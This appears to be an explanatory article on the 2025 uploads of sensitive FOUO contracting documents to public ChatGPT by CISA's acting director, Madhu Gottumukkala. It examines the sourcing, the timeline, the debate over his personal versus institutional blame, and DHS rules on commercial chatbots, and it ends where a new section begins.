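# Madhu Gottumukkala's uploads of sensitive CISA documents to public ChatGPT

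## What was reported, and about whom

Madhu Gottumukkala is an American information-technology executive who was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, from May 2025 to February 2026. On 27 January 2026 Politico, citing four unnamed officials, reported that he had put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, in the summer of 2025. CISA responded that he had permission to use the tool and that his use was short and limited. Nobody has published the documents, which the officials said were not classified.

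### The agency and its acting head

CISA, created in 2018, is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It mainly defends the computer networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the owners of critical infrastructure, such as pipelines and financial systems, defend theirs. In *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*, his written testimony to a House committee, Gottumukkala (2026) listed some of this work: free security assessments for state and local governments, shared warnings about threats, and three emergency directives in 2025 to protect federal networks. Such directives bind other civilian agencies, so the head of CISA has some power over how they secure their systems. A lapse over sensitive files, if there was one, was therefore bound to draw more notice at CISA than elsewhere. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary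 Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala that protecting sensitive information "starts at the top".

The president nominates CISA's director and the Senate confirms the choice. While the post is empty, an acting director does the job. Starks (2026), in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?*, reported that Gottumukkala's successor, as acting director, could normally serve 210 days, though a former official whom Starks interviewed thought that naming a nominee stops the count. Senate confirmation also requires vetting by an outside body, which an acting director can skip.

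Sean Plankey was the nominee to lead CISA during Gottumukkala's tenure, but senators of both parties had placed holds on him over disputes with CISA or the Coast Guard, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Plankey withdrew in April 2026. That November, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief at the data-analysis company Palantir. CISA had by then gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026). Gottumukkala's entire time in charge was within that period.

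Before joining South Dakota's government, Gottumukkala worked for private companies, including the hospital group Sanford Health, CallHealth and the conferencing firm Polycom, according to SecurityWeek. He became the state's chief technology officer in August 2024, and a month later Kristi Noem, then governor, made him its chief information officer. Noem later became Trump's Secretary of Homeland Security and appointed him deputy director of CISA. When CISA announced the appointment, it credited him with more than 24 years in information technology and a doctorate in information systems from Dakota State University. In describing his past duties, CISA mentioned cybersecurity only for the state job. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, later described him as a reliable political ally of the administration with close ties to Noem.

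The exact day Gottumukkala took charge is uncertain. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA’s executive director is leaving the agency* (2025) says he joined in late April, but that is probably when he was appointed; other accounts say he arrived in May. Bridget Bean, a senior CISA official, was still acting director when she testified to Congress in early May. Published dates for the handover range from 19 to 30 May. CISA's announcement of 19 May still describes Bean as performing the director's duties, which suggests a later date. CISA's *Dr. Madhu Gottumukkala*, his official biography, lists him as both deputy director and acting director from then on. He was certainly in charge by July and August, but he may still have been only the deputy when he first asked for ChatGPT.

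### The marking and the two chatbots

"For Official Use Only" (FOUO) is a DHS marking for unclassified information that is sensitive and not meant for public release. It is separate from the classification levels of confidential, secret and top secret, so mishandling an FOUO document does not in itself mean leaking classified information.

Public ChatGPT is the consumer service that anyone can open in a browser, as distinct from the versions OpenAI sells to businesses and governments. "Public" refers to this open access and does not mean that OpenAI publishes the conversations. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) explained that a file attached to a chat still leaves the user's network and goes to OpenAI, which may use it to improve the answers other people get. DHS built its own chatbot, DHSChat, for its staff and configured it to keep what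 they type inside federal networks.

### The order of events

DHS had barred most of its staff from using ChatGPT by the time Gottumukkala asked for access. In an official notice, *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools*, Murray (2025) told Coast Guard members on 25 June that new DHS rules no longer let them use commercial tools like ChatGPT for work, and pointed them to three federal ones. It is less clear when DHS issued the rules.

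| Date | Event | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| By early summer 2025 | DHS bars most staff from ChatGPT | Officials cited by Politico; the Coast Guard notice |
| Soon after his arrival in May 2025 | Gottumukkala asks CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for permission to use it | Three officials |
| Unknown, by mid-July 2025 | He receives a temporary exception | CISA |
| Summer 2025, no day given | He uploads contracting documents marked FOUO | Four officials |
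| Mid-July 2025 | He uses ChatGPT for the last time | CISA |
| August 2025 | CISA's security sensors flag the uploads | Four officials; one of them places several alerts in the first week |
| August 2025 | He meets CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel about the incident and the handling of FOUO material | Four officials |
| After the alerts | Senior DHS officials review whether the uploads did harm | Two officials |
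| 21 January 2026 | He testifies to the House Homeland Security Committee; his written statement does not mention ChatGPT | Published testimony |
| 27 January 2026 | Politico publishes its report | Grassley's letter, which cites it |
| 5 February 2026 | Grassley writes to him, asking for answers by 19 February | Published letter |
| 26 February 2026 | DHS moves him to a post at its headquarters, and Nick Andersen becomes acting director | A senior DHS official |

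The reporting is weakest on its claim that the uploads happened in the summer of 2025. No official, named or unnamed, has given a date for an upload. Hansen, a reporter for the government-technology outlet MeriTalk, noticed that CISA's date for Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT falls before the August warnings.

Freestone (2026) later wrote in *CISA’s ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem* that the uploads took place "between mid-July and early August 2025". That range seems to combine CISA's date for the last use with the officials' date for the alerts. If CISA is right about mid-July, the uploads happened no later than the start of that range.

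The 2026 dates are much firmer because Grassley's letter and the testimony are public documents, and a senior DHS official confirmed the change of leadership to both Axios and MeriTalk.

### What the account rests on

The American Bazaar (2026), an Indian American news site that summarised Politico's report two days after it appeared, gives the fullest count of how many officials supported each claim. Besides the points in the chronology, all four officials said the files were unclassified. Two said Gottumukkala reviewed what he had uploaded with senior DHS officials. Only one official made the harshest accusation in the coverage, that Gottumukkala "forced CISA's hand into making them give him ChatGPT" and then abused it, but it was repeated as widely as anything the four agreed on.

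The outlets that relayed the report describe its four official sources only as familiar with the incident. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one official's account, but they may not be four separate witnesses. It is unknown whether any of them saw the files or the alerts, or whether they all learned of the matter from the same few meetings.

They were also speaking amid conflict within the department. In December 2025 Politico had reported that at least six career employees were on leave after Gottumukkala failed a polygraph, which DHS called "unsanctioned". When a congressman asked him at a hearing in January 2026 whether he was aware that he had failed it, Gottumukkala twice replied that he did not "accept the premise of that characterization". This conflict gives officials a good reason to withhold their names, and it could also give some of them a reason to want him gone. Neither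 possibility makes their account false, and CISA has not publicly contradicted its central point, that FOUO documents went into ChatGPT.

Some of the counts vary in the retellings. The American Bazaar and TechRepublic both attribute the DHS review to all four officials at the start but to only two of them further down. The lower number is safer. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, attributes the claim that Gottumukkala asked for special permission to all four, while the other two outlets attribute it to three. Pandagle also gives mid-July as the period of the authorisation, but CISA had given it as the time of his last use. These errors are small, but they are a reason not to rely on any detail that appears in only one summary.

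Reporters have named several people who would know more. TechRepublic reported that two DHS officials helped to assess the harm, Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, and Antoine McCord, its chief information officer. Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT*, an undated web article and a weak source, cites only one official for each man's role. The two CISA officials at the August meetings were Robert Costello, the chief information officer, and Spencer Fisher, the chief counsel. Mazzara and Costello did not respond to requests for comment, and reporters could not reach McCord or Fisher.

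The only on-the-record account is a statement that Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, emailed to Politico and MeriTalk. Because of that statement, the evidence for the exception does not depend on Politico's sources, as the evidence for the uploads does. In the passages that outlets have quoted, McCarthy confirms that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT but does not mention documents. Neither CISA nor OpenAI immediately answered The Independent's request for comment for *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*.

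Grassley's letter cites only Politico for the facts of the case, and the first of his eight questions is whether Politico's allegations are accurate, so the letter is not a second, official confirmation. It is more useful as a list of what was not public in February 2026: the records behind the permission, any guidance on its scope, the uploaded files, the findings of the review, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the material. No document from the uploads, no security log and no part of the review has since been published.

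### The figure of "at least four documents"

Many retellings say that Gottumukkala uploaded at least four documents, but the summaries of Politico's report in The American Bazaar, TechRepublic, The Independent and MeriTalk don't give a number. The figure had appeared by 29 January 2026, when Pandagle wrote that an internal CISA audit had flagged at least four documents, without saying who had described the audit. Rude Vulture gives the same number and mentions a "routine audit" of the prompts sent to ChatGPT, with no clear source for either.

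By September the figure appeared to have an official source. Freestone, also writing for TechRepublic, linked the words "at least four sensitive government documents" to Grassley's letter. The letter doesn't include that number. Grassley asks for "a copy and list of all documents you uploaded", which suggests he didn't have the list.

The figure of four may still be right, and could have come from one of the officials who spoke to Politico or from someone who knew what the audit found. Or someone may have confused it with the number of officials, which was also four. The alerts can't be used to count the files, because one file can trigger several alerts and a poorly written rule can miss a file. No named source has given a count, but the four officials' accounts do indicate that he uploaded more than one contracting document marked FOUO.

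## The main views of the episode

Nobody has publicly disputed that Gottumukkala had special permission to use ChatGPT, but people have drawn three conclusions from it. Some officials and outside critics think the permission makes his conduct worse, because he sought it and then misused it. CISA says the permission made his use legitimate. Other commentators mainly blame the institution, which opened a blocked tool to a senior official and, in their view, did too little to govern how he used it. The advocacy group Public Citizen has argued for both the first and third views.

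### Personal misconduct

The case against Gottumukkala, by the officials' account, is that he asked for ChatGPT despite the department's block and then uploaded the kind of material the block was meant to protect. The department was concerned that outside systems might retain or reuse sensitive information, TechRepublic reported. One official told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT, "and then he abused it".

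The first of the two accusations in that remark is that Gottumukkala pressured CISA. In the published quotes, the official doesn't explain whether Gottumukkala gave an order, kept asking or relied on his rank. Even a polite request could have been hard for CISA's information office to refuse, since he outranked the people who had to decide on it.

The second accusation, abuse, is the more serious. It implies that the permission had limits that he knew or should have known. Gottumukkala had to ask for an exemption, so he knew the tool was blocked and had every reason to find out why. That makes a plea of ignorance much weaker from him than from a new employee who pastes a sensitive file into a chatbot. The files also carried a marking that restricted their release, and he had worked in information technology for more than two decades before he took over an agency that tells others how to protect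 their networks.

This argument holds even if the uploads did no harm. According to TechRepublic, DHS policy calls for an investigation when sensitive but unclassified information is exposed, and for a decision on whether to discipline anyone. Penalties can range from retraining or a formal warning to the suspension or loss of a security clearance. An ordinary employee could therefore lose a clearance over FOUO material, and critics see no reason to hold the head of the agency to a lower standard.

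The consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen published an undated statement, *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, after Grassley's letter. In it, the group's technology advocate J.B. Branch wrote that one might expect such a mistake "from an intern on their first day", but called it "a fireable offense" and "not a teachable moment" for the director of CISA. Branch urged senators to hold a public hearing at once and have Gottumukkala explain himself there. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called Gottumukkala "in over his head, if not unfit to lead", according to Hansen.

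The critics disagree about Gottumukkala's state of mind. "Abused" suggests that he knew he was doing something wrong. Branch wrote of a "mistake" and of "recklessness", which suggest carelessness. A news item reproduced in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Cybersecurity Chief’s AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review* goes further and says he uploaded the documents "accidentally", a word that doesn't appear in the published quotations from the officials who spoke to Politico. The difference would matter to a disciplinary board, but it matters less to Branch's argument that someone in that job should not have made the mistake at all.

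### Authorised use

In a brief defence, CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". According to The American Bazaar, she also said that he last used the tool in mid-July 2025, before the alerts the officials described, under "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees". She added that CISA still blocks ChatGPT by default for anyone without an exception. Hansen also quoted her as saying that CISA was "unwavering in its commitment to harnessing AI" to modernise government and carry out an executive order by President Trump.

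CISA again cited the temporary exception in a statement on 28 January, the day after Politico published its story, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026).

The defence of Gottumukkala relies on CISA's account that ChatGPT was blocked by default at DHS, with exceptions for people who obtained permission. If DHS had banned it outright, any use would have broken the rules. On CISA's account, he got approval from the office that could lift the block, used the tool for a short time and stopped. His defenders can also point out that he used it openly, while many office workers do so without telling their employer.

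McCarthy's phrase "granted to some employees" is also a response to the charge of special treatment. If CISA was already giving other people exceptions, it had a procedure for them, and Gottumukkala may not have needed to force the agency to give him one. But she didn't say how many employees had exceptions, what jobs they did or whether any got theirs before he did. If the office first made an exception for him and only later extended it to others, her phrase would be true, and the official's complaint could be too.

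Defenders can add that none of the files were classified, though this comes from officials cited by Politico, not from CISA. They can also argue that the security alerts are a sign that the "DHS controls" were working, since the department noticed the uploads and looked into them. CISA has not made that argument, which would be awkward for the agency because it would confirm the uploads.

McCarthy's appeal to the president's policy referred to Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 January 2025. His order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, 60 days to revise two earlier memos on AI. He did not directly tell agencies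 to adopt AI tools.

That instruction came on 3 April 2025 from OMB's director, Russell Vought. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies that they "must lean forward on adopting effective, mission-enabling AI" and remove bureaucratic requirements that held it back. He also encouraged federal workers to embrace AI "at all levels". The White House (2025) presented the new memos as the fulfilment of Trump's order, so McCarthy had some basis for treating the order as a call to use AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) contrasted the administration's "forward-leaning" attitude with the previous administration's "risk-averse approach". An agency head who arrived about a month later could reasonably have concluded that his superiors wanted him to try these tools.

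But they had not told him to ignore the rules on sensitive information. Vought wrote that his memo "does not supersede" more general federal policies and that agencies must still comply with them. He also advised agencies, when buying AI, to write contracts that stop vendors from using government data to improve their commercial products without express permission. Trump's action plan also called for faster adoption in government, but it came too late to have influenced Gottumukkala if CISA's dates are right. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI policies, dates the plan to 23 July.

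Permission to use ChatGPT would excuse the uploads only if it covered documents marked FOUO, and McCarthy did not say that it did in the remarks that were published. Public Citizen opened its press release by describing Gottumukkala as "authorized to upload" FOUO contracting materials, but it gave no source, and the description goes beyond anything CISA is known to have said. If it were correct, it would help him considerably, and whoever gave the authorisation would face the harder questions.

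Gottumukkala's defenders also have to show, as a lesser point, that the actual scope of his use matched the intended scope. McCarthy described what Gottumukkala did as "short-term and limited". In his letter, Grassley took those words to describe what Gottumukkala's access "was supposed to be", and asked him separately for the intended and actual scope of his use.

### Institutional failure

Tim Freestone's September 2026 article for TechRepublic has the clearest version of the third view. Freestone wrote that the incident took only "an authorized user, an approved exception, and an ordinary work task", without an attacker breaking in. He mainly argues that an organisation can approve a tool and still fail to govern what people do with it.

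CISA's exception illustrates the distinction. An office can decide once, and record, that an employee may use ChatGPT. But each time the employee attaches a file, someone has to decide whether that file may go to an outside company. If the office makes only the first decision, the employee makes all the others alone, probably in the middle of some other task. A careful employee may get them right for months, but the organisation has no assurance of it. On this view, replacing Gottumukkala with a more cautious director would leave the same weakness for the next person with an exception.

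Freestone then applied the point to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. He argued that as companies give agents access to contracts, customer records and internal systems, they need to know who is accountable for each agent and for the authority it has. Nobody has reported that an agent was involved at CISA. The officials described a person uploading files to a chatbot. Freestone used the episode to open a broader argument about business software.

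He also has a commercial interest in that argument. TechRepublic's author page lists him as chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which secures the sensitive content that organisations send by email, file sharing and similar channels, according to Smart Industry's *Tim Freestone*. The company also offers Kiteworks Compliant AI and wants more regulated businesses and government agencies to adopt its platform, as SalesTechStar's *Kiteworks Appoints Julia Rasekhi as SVP, Strategic Partnerships & Strategy* reported. According to Kitcaster's *Tim Freestone*, a promotional biography, he ran the company's marketing for five years and regularly argues that people and AI agents who handle sensitive data need the same standard of control. His employer could therefore gain customers among readers who accept his diagnosis of CISA. His distinction between approving a tool and governing its use may still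 be sound, but he isn't a disinterested judge of its importance.

Others reached similar conclusions. In KBI Media's *Cybersecurity Chief’s AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, Chris Hutchins, who runs a data-strategy consultancy, called the episode "a problem of governance and workflows" rather than an AI problem. He said chatbots feel informal, which lowers people's guard. He too works in the field whose importance he was stressing. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and has no such product to sell, told KBI Media that education about privacy and security had been "largely missing from the massive push toward AI adoption". She added that organisations don't seem to learn from one another's documented failures.

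Lack of education is an odd explanation for the uploads, since Gottumukkala has a doctorate in information systems. A possible reply, from Branch's statement for Public Citizen, is that "supposed 'experts'" also make this mistake because the technology gives them a false sense of security. If expertise doesn't prevent the mistake, an organisation can't rely on the judgment of its senior people and needs controls that work for everyone. This is how Branch could demand Gottumukkala's dismissal and also blame "procurement and governance failures, not just individual judgment". Branch did not say what the procurement failure was, but it may be that employees who use a consumer chatbot lack the contract terms that Vought wanted agencies to negotiate.

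Vought's memo offers some further support for this view, though none of these commentators cited it. Vought required agencies to set "clear expectations for their workforce on appropriate AI use" and said they should write a policy on generative AI, with safeguards and oversight, within 270 days, which gave them until late December 2025. Agencies were thus told to adopt AI quickly, months before their rules for using it were due. DHS already had restrictions in force by the summer, but Gottumukkala's exception exempted him from at least one. The guidance that Grassley requested would show what, if anything, replaced that restriction.

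Even the official's harshest remark can be read as a criticism of the institution. If a new arrival could force the information office to unblock a tool, the office either could not refuse a superior or did not think anyone would support it if it did. People who blame Gottumukkala will fault him for the pressure, while those who blame the institution will ask why a senior official could get an exception without approval from someone outside his chain of command, if in fact he did.

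### Where the views part

Some of the disagreements are about facts, which records could settle:

- Did the exception cover documents marked FOUO, or only access to the website?
- What were the "DHS controls", and did they apply to files that he attached?
- Did Gottumukkala put pressure on the information office, or did he follow a procedure that other employees were already using?
- Did anyone tell him what he must keep out of ChatGPT?
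- Did he stop in mid-July, as CISA says?

Others are about judgement, and people could still disagree about them with every record in front of them:

- Does permission from the responsible office excuse a senior official, or should he have known better whatever it allowed?
- How much should it count in his favour that the files were unclassified?
- If both he and the procedure failed, is dismissal a fair response, or does it let the institution avoid fixing the procedure?

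## What the ChatGPT exception allowed

CISA has confirmed that Gottumukkala could use ChatGPT, but it has not said what information he could put into it. The department's earlier rules suggest that his exception did not cover FOUO documents. When DHS let its staff use commercial chatbots, from 2023 to 2025, it allowed them to enter only publicly available information. An exception that covered FOUO documents would have given Gottumukkala more freedom than the department's general policy ever gave its staff.

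### From approval to a ban

In a memo dated 24 October 2023, Eric Hysen, then chief information officer of DHS, allowed staff to use commercial chatbots. Hysen wrote that the department would keep a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. "Open-source" here means publicly available. The approved tools included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Hysen suggested that staff use them to write first drafts, research public sources and prepare for meetings.

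Hysen also required employees to get their supervisor's approval, protect department data and complete training in responsible AI use, on top of the yearly courses on personal information and cybersecurity, MeriTalk reported. He told FedScoop that the policy covered only public tools and was separate from any plans to build generative AI into the department's own systems.

Before approving each product, DHS reviewed its likely uses, security, terms of service and any privacy or civil rights problems. A privacy assessment that DHS (2023) published that November covered more than a dozen risks, according to MeriTalk. One was that staff would mishandle answers containing personal information. The department considered this risk "partially mitigated" because users had to take training and follow rules of behaviour, so the safeguard was largely the employee's own conduct. The department's inspector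 general later audited its use of AI. Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, an article covering the audit, described an approval process that lacked rigorous criteria and relied on AI vendors to assess themselves.

By the end of 2024, commercial chatbots were in ordinary use at DHS. In an archived inventory of its AI projects, DHS (2025) described them as permitted in "day-to-day work". The limit on data had not changed. Michael Boyce, the director of the department's AI Corps, who announced DHSChat that December, wrote in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024) that staff could use ChatGPT and Claude "on publicly available information only", and that thousands of them had taken the training.

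In January 2025 Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed Directive 139-08, a department-wide directive on AI that replaced an August 2023 policy statement, FedScoop reported. According to CDO Magazine, the directive's prohibited uses included sharing DHS data with third parties "for uses that are prohibited by law or DHS policy". This prohibition therefore applied to sending a file to OpenAI only if some other law or policy barred it, and Hysen's limit barred it for files that were not public.

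Antoine McCord, who had since become the department's chief information officer, revoked the approvals for commercial tools in a May 2025 memo. The next month, Murray notified the Coast Guard that, under the new policy, staff had to stop using commercial tools for work immediately and cancel any subscriptions. Murray did not mention any exceptions.

In practice, a tool seems to have counted as "commercial" because of where it sent data, regardless of who made the underlying model. Boyce wrote that DHSChat used the same AI technology as ChatGPT and Claude. Murray contrasted "commercial tools on internet" with federal ones that offered a secure environment for sensitive files.

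Gottumukkala arrived at CISA in the same month as McCord's memo. If his exception only restored the rules DHS employees had followed before the memo, he could have asked ChatGPT to summarise a published report or help draft a public speech. He could not have uploaded documents marked FOUO, because that marking means the information is not for public release. His defenders therefore need evidence that whoever lifted the ban for him also dropped the older limit on data.

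### The chatbot that could take FOUO files

DHS already had a chatbot, DHSChat, for the kind of file that the officials described. Boyce wrote that it would let employees summarise complex documents, write computer code and do repetitive tasks "using nonpublic data". GovExec (2024) reported that DHSChat had much the same underlying capabilities as commercial tools but ran in a closed environment.

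The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* lists the information that members may put into DHSChat, including FOUO, personal information, law-enforcement-sensitive material, sensitive security information, and Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) with "no special designations". CUI is the government-wide system of categories and rules meant to replace agency markings such as FOUO. Users could upload up to 20 documents.

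This guidance was for the Coast Guard, but DHSChat belonged to the whole department, so it was presumably as safe for a CISA official's FOUO files as for a Coast Guard officer's. A CISA official could therefore probably have put a contracting document marked FOUO into DHSChat, unless the document also had a special designation that ruled this out.

At least some people at CISA probably had DHSChat by July 2025. Boyce wrote that at launch it was open to all of the roughly 19,000 employees at DHS headquarters and to selected pilot users in ten operating agencies. CISA probably did not count as headquarters, because DHS (2025) listed it as a separate component, with 15 AI projects of its own, alongside agencies such as the Coast Guard. But DHS has only eight main operational components, so a pilot across ten agencies very probably included CISA. In late June 2025, DHSChat had just become available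 to everyone in the Coast Guard, which suggests that DHS was widening access as it closed off the commercial tools. It is unclear when, or whether, the rest of CISA's staff got it that summer.

Even if most of his staff were still waiting, the head of the agency could presumably have got a place in the pilot. He may still have had an innocent reason to want ChatGPT. He may have known it from earlier jobs, or found it better at some tasks, and wanted it for work with public information while using DHSChat for the rest. DHS staff could divide their work this way between December 2024 and May 2025. An exception on those terms would have been reasonable, but it would not have covered the uploads.

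If Gottumukkala didn't have DHSChat, it is easier to understand why he wanted a chatbot. But that wouldn't mean he was allowed to upload For Official Use Only (FOUO) files to public ChatGPT.

### Four separate permissions

An employee may need four different permissions to put a sensitive file into an outside chatbot. People often call all four permission to "use ChatGPT", which is one reason CISA's defence and the officials' accusation can seem to contradict each other when they may not.

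| Permission | What it decides | What CISA has said about Gottumukkala |
|---|---|---|
| To reach the website | Whether the agency's network lets the browser open ChatGPT | He had an exception from the default block |
| To use an account for work | Whether the employee may do official business there | He had permission to "use ChatGPT", which implies this |
| To enter a class of data | Whether that business may involve, say, FOUO files or only public information | Nothing in the published quotations |
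| To depart from a handling rule | Whether a protected document may go somewhere that the rules on its marking would not normally allow | Nothing in the published quotations |

CISA's case is strongest on access to the website, since nobody disputes that Gottumukkala had an exception from the block. Its case that he was allowed to use the tool for work is nearly as strong. It would be strange for an agency to unblock a chatbot on its own network for purely private use, and CISA spokeswoman McCarthy linked the episode to the agency's plans for AI.

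Neither permission settles what data he could enter. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) made ChatGPT available in all its operating divisions, but in its privacy assessment of the tool, HHS (2025) prohibited employees from entering CUI, procurement-sensitive information and internal deliberations, among other things. An HHS employee who uploaded sensitive contracting papers would have broken the rules even though the tool was approved. Hysen's policy at DHS had worked the same way.

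A defender could reply that an acting director works mostly with non-public information. Whoever approved his request knew his position and could have guessed that he would want to use ChatGPT on such information. On this reading, permission to use ChatGPT for work implied permission to use it on the documents his work involved.

The argument is somewhat plausible as an explanation of what Gottumukkala may have believed, and it would count against an office that gave him access without asking what he wanted it for. It is less convincing about what he was permitted to do. DHS and HHS had both treated approving a chatbot and approving the data used with it as separate decisions, and DHS had done so for all its staff until that May. An official who wanted to depart from such a well-established limit would normally say so in writing.

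Even explicit permission to enter FOUO files might not have been enough. The office that manages a network can decide which websites its users may open, but it can't necessarily change the handling rules for a marked document. Those rules may come from the department or from the office that created the document. If CISA's information office told him he could enter FOUO files but had no authority to allow it, most of the blame would shift from him to that office, though the files would still have gone to a company that was not cleared to receive them.

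### What "DHS controls" could mean

McCarthy said "DHS controls" were in place but did not describe them in her published remarks. The phrase could refer to several different things, some of which would help Gottumukkala much more than others.

The controls could have been software that monitored the connection. Data loss prevention tools inspect outgoing data and can record a transfer, warn about it or block it. If DHS only recorded his transfers, the controls could have worked as designed while the files left the network. If DHS had set the software to block FOUO documents, it failed, according to the officials' account, perhaps because no rule matched these files.

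Or it could mean account settings, such as one that tells OpenAI not to train its models on the conversations. That would limit what OpenAI did with a file after receiving it, but would not make OpenAI an authorised recipient.

The phrase could also refer to written conditions like those of 2023, which required users to complete the training, follow the rules of behaviour and enter only public information. This reading would be the worst for Gottumukkala, because the uploads would then have broken the terms of the permission that CISA cites in his defence. Or McCarthy may have meant only that the exception applied to named people for a fixed time.

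According to TechRepublic, DHSChat keeps users' inputs inside federal networks, and no control could have given public ChatGPT the same protection. DHS might have blocked or recorded a sensitive upload, but any file that got through would have gone to OpenAI.

### Who granted it, to whom and for how long

CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer granted the exception soon after Gottumukkala took charge, according to officials cited in IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala*. It isn't publicly known whether Robert Costello, who headed that office, approved the request himself, left it to a subordinate or objected to it.

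It is also unclear whether CISA's office could grant such an exception alone. McCord's memo set policy for DHS, CISA's parent department. Yet McCarthy spoke of "CISA's security posture", and Bloomberg Law described an exception from the agency's own block. Lifting that block would let Gottumukkala reach ChatGPT, but it would not exempt him from the department's ban on using commercial tools for work unless McCord had let the heads of component offices make exceptions or had agreed to this one. Hansen reported that the DHS prohibition applied to "most employees", so some exceptions were evidently possible. The reference to "DHS controls" may mean that the department knew of the exception and had set terms for it, but it could equally mean that CISA relied on security software that DHS already ran.

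The order of events in May could also matter. If CISA gave Gottumukkala access before McCord issued the memo, the revocation may have ended his permission along with everyone else's, and he would have needed a new one. But the officials describe him asking for a tool that other employees could not open, which suggests he got access after the memo.

McCarthy's "some employees" could mean a few people or hundreds, and CISA has not said whether they all had the same terms. A malware analyst who wants to test how ChatGPT responds to malicious code needs access to the site but has no reason to upload contracts, and an office might well approve such a request without considering FOUO. If the acting director's exception used the same standard form, its terms probably didn't mention contracting documents.

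The length of the exception is equally unclear. If McCarthy's date for Gottumukkala's last use of ChatGPT is right, Gottumukkala used it for at most about two and a half months. But his permission could have expired before that date or still been in effect in August.

IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* treated McCarthy's date as "disproving" the officials' timeline. That is too strong, because CISA has offered only its statement in support of the date. If Gottumukkala did use ChatGPT in August, the end date of the exception matters, because any uploads after it expired would have been made without permission, whatever the exception had allowed in June.

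### The records that would settle its scope

A few ordinary administrative records could answer most of these questions. Grassley asked for several of them in his letter.

- **The request and the approval.** These would show the reason that Gottumukkala gave, who approved it, on what authority and until when.
- **Any conditions attached.** A sentence such as "public information only" would largely decide the case against him, while "up to and including FOUO" would largely decide it for him, provided that the person who wrote it had the power to allow this.
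- **His training record and any rules of behaviour that he accepted.** These would show what he had been told, which matters for blame even if the exception itself was badly drafted.
- **The list of other exceptions.** This would show whether other people already had them when he asked, and whether his terms were unusual.
- **The security settings for his account and device.** These would show what McCarthy meant by "DHS controls".
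- **Any correspondence with McCord's office.** This would show whether the department agreed to the exception or learned of it afterwards.

The approval could turn out to be one line in a help-desk system. That would show that nobody had defined its scope, and the question would again be what a person in Gottumukkala's position should have assumed. The safer assumption was that the old limit on data still applied, since nothing he is known to have received removed it.

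### The rules in 2026

According to McCarthy, CISA's default block was still in place in January 2026. DHS has since revised its AI directive. The new version took effect in September 2026 and is mostly in line with the January 2025 version, according to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). None of the changes Wilkinson describes restores general access to commercial chatbots, so McCord's ban probably still stands, though DHS has not publicly confirmed this.

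The revision makes exceptions easier to grant. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, if the waiver is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman, policy counsel at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the officer can grant a waiver without independent review by privacy or civil rights staff, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, thought any competent chief AI officer could put together a justification for a waiver.

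Bowman and Levinson-Waldman worried mainly about surveillance, but their objections also apply to a case like Gottumukkala's. According to CISA, his exception was at least temporary. Under the new provision, a senior official could receive an indefinite waiver of the directive's limits on sharing data with third parties, and the public might never hear of it. The waiver power cannot justify the 2025 uploads, because it took effect more than a year later. It also covers only the directive's requirements, so it would not by itself lift handling rules from other sources.

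Meanwhile, the department has continued to build AI systems inside its own networks. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another DHS agency, has been developing a platform called STELLA that would let its developers use language models inside the agency's secure cloud, with logging and access controls. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, reported that the agency had expected a first release that summer but was still deciding on the architecture and models.

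In October 2026, DHS also ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the Chinese model DeepSeek, citing the transfer of data to servers in China and the risk of malware, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026).

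## How sensitive the contracting files were

Officials described the files as unclassified contracting documents marked FOUO ("for official use only"). DHS uses that marking for a very wide range of information, so the files could have been almost harmless or quite damaging. The possible harm depends on what they contained and whether companies were still competing for the contracts.

### What the marking means

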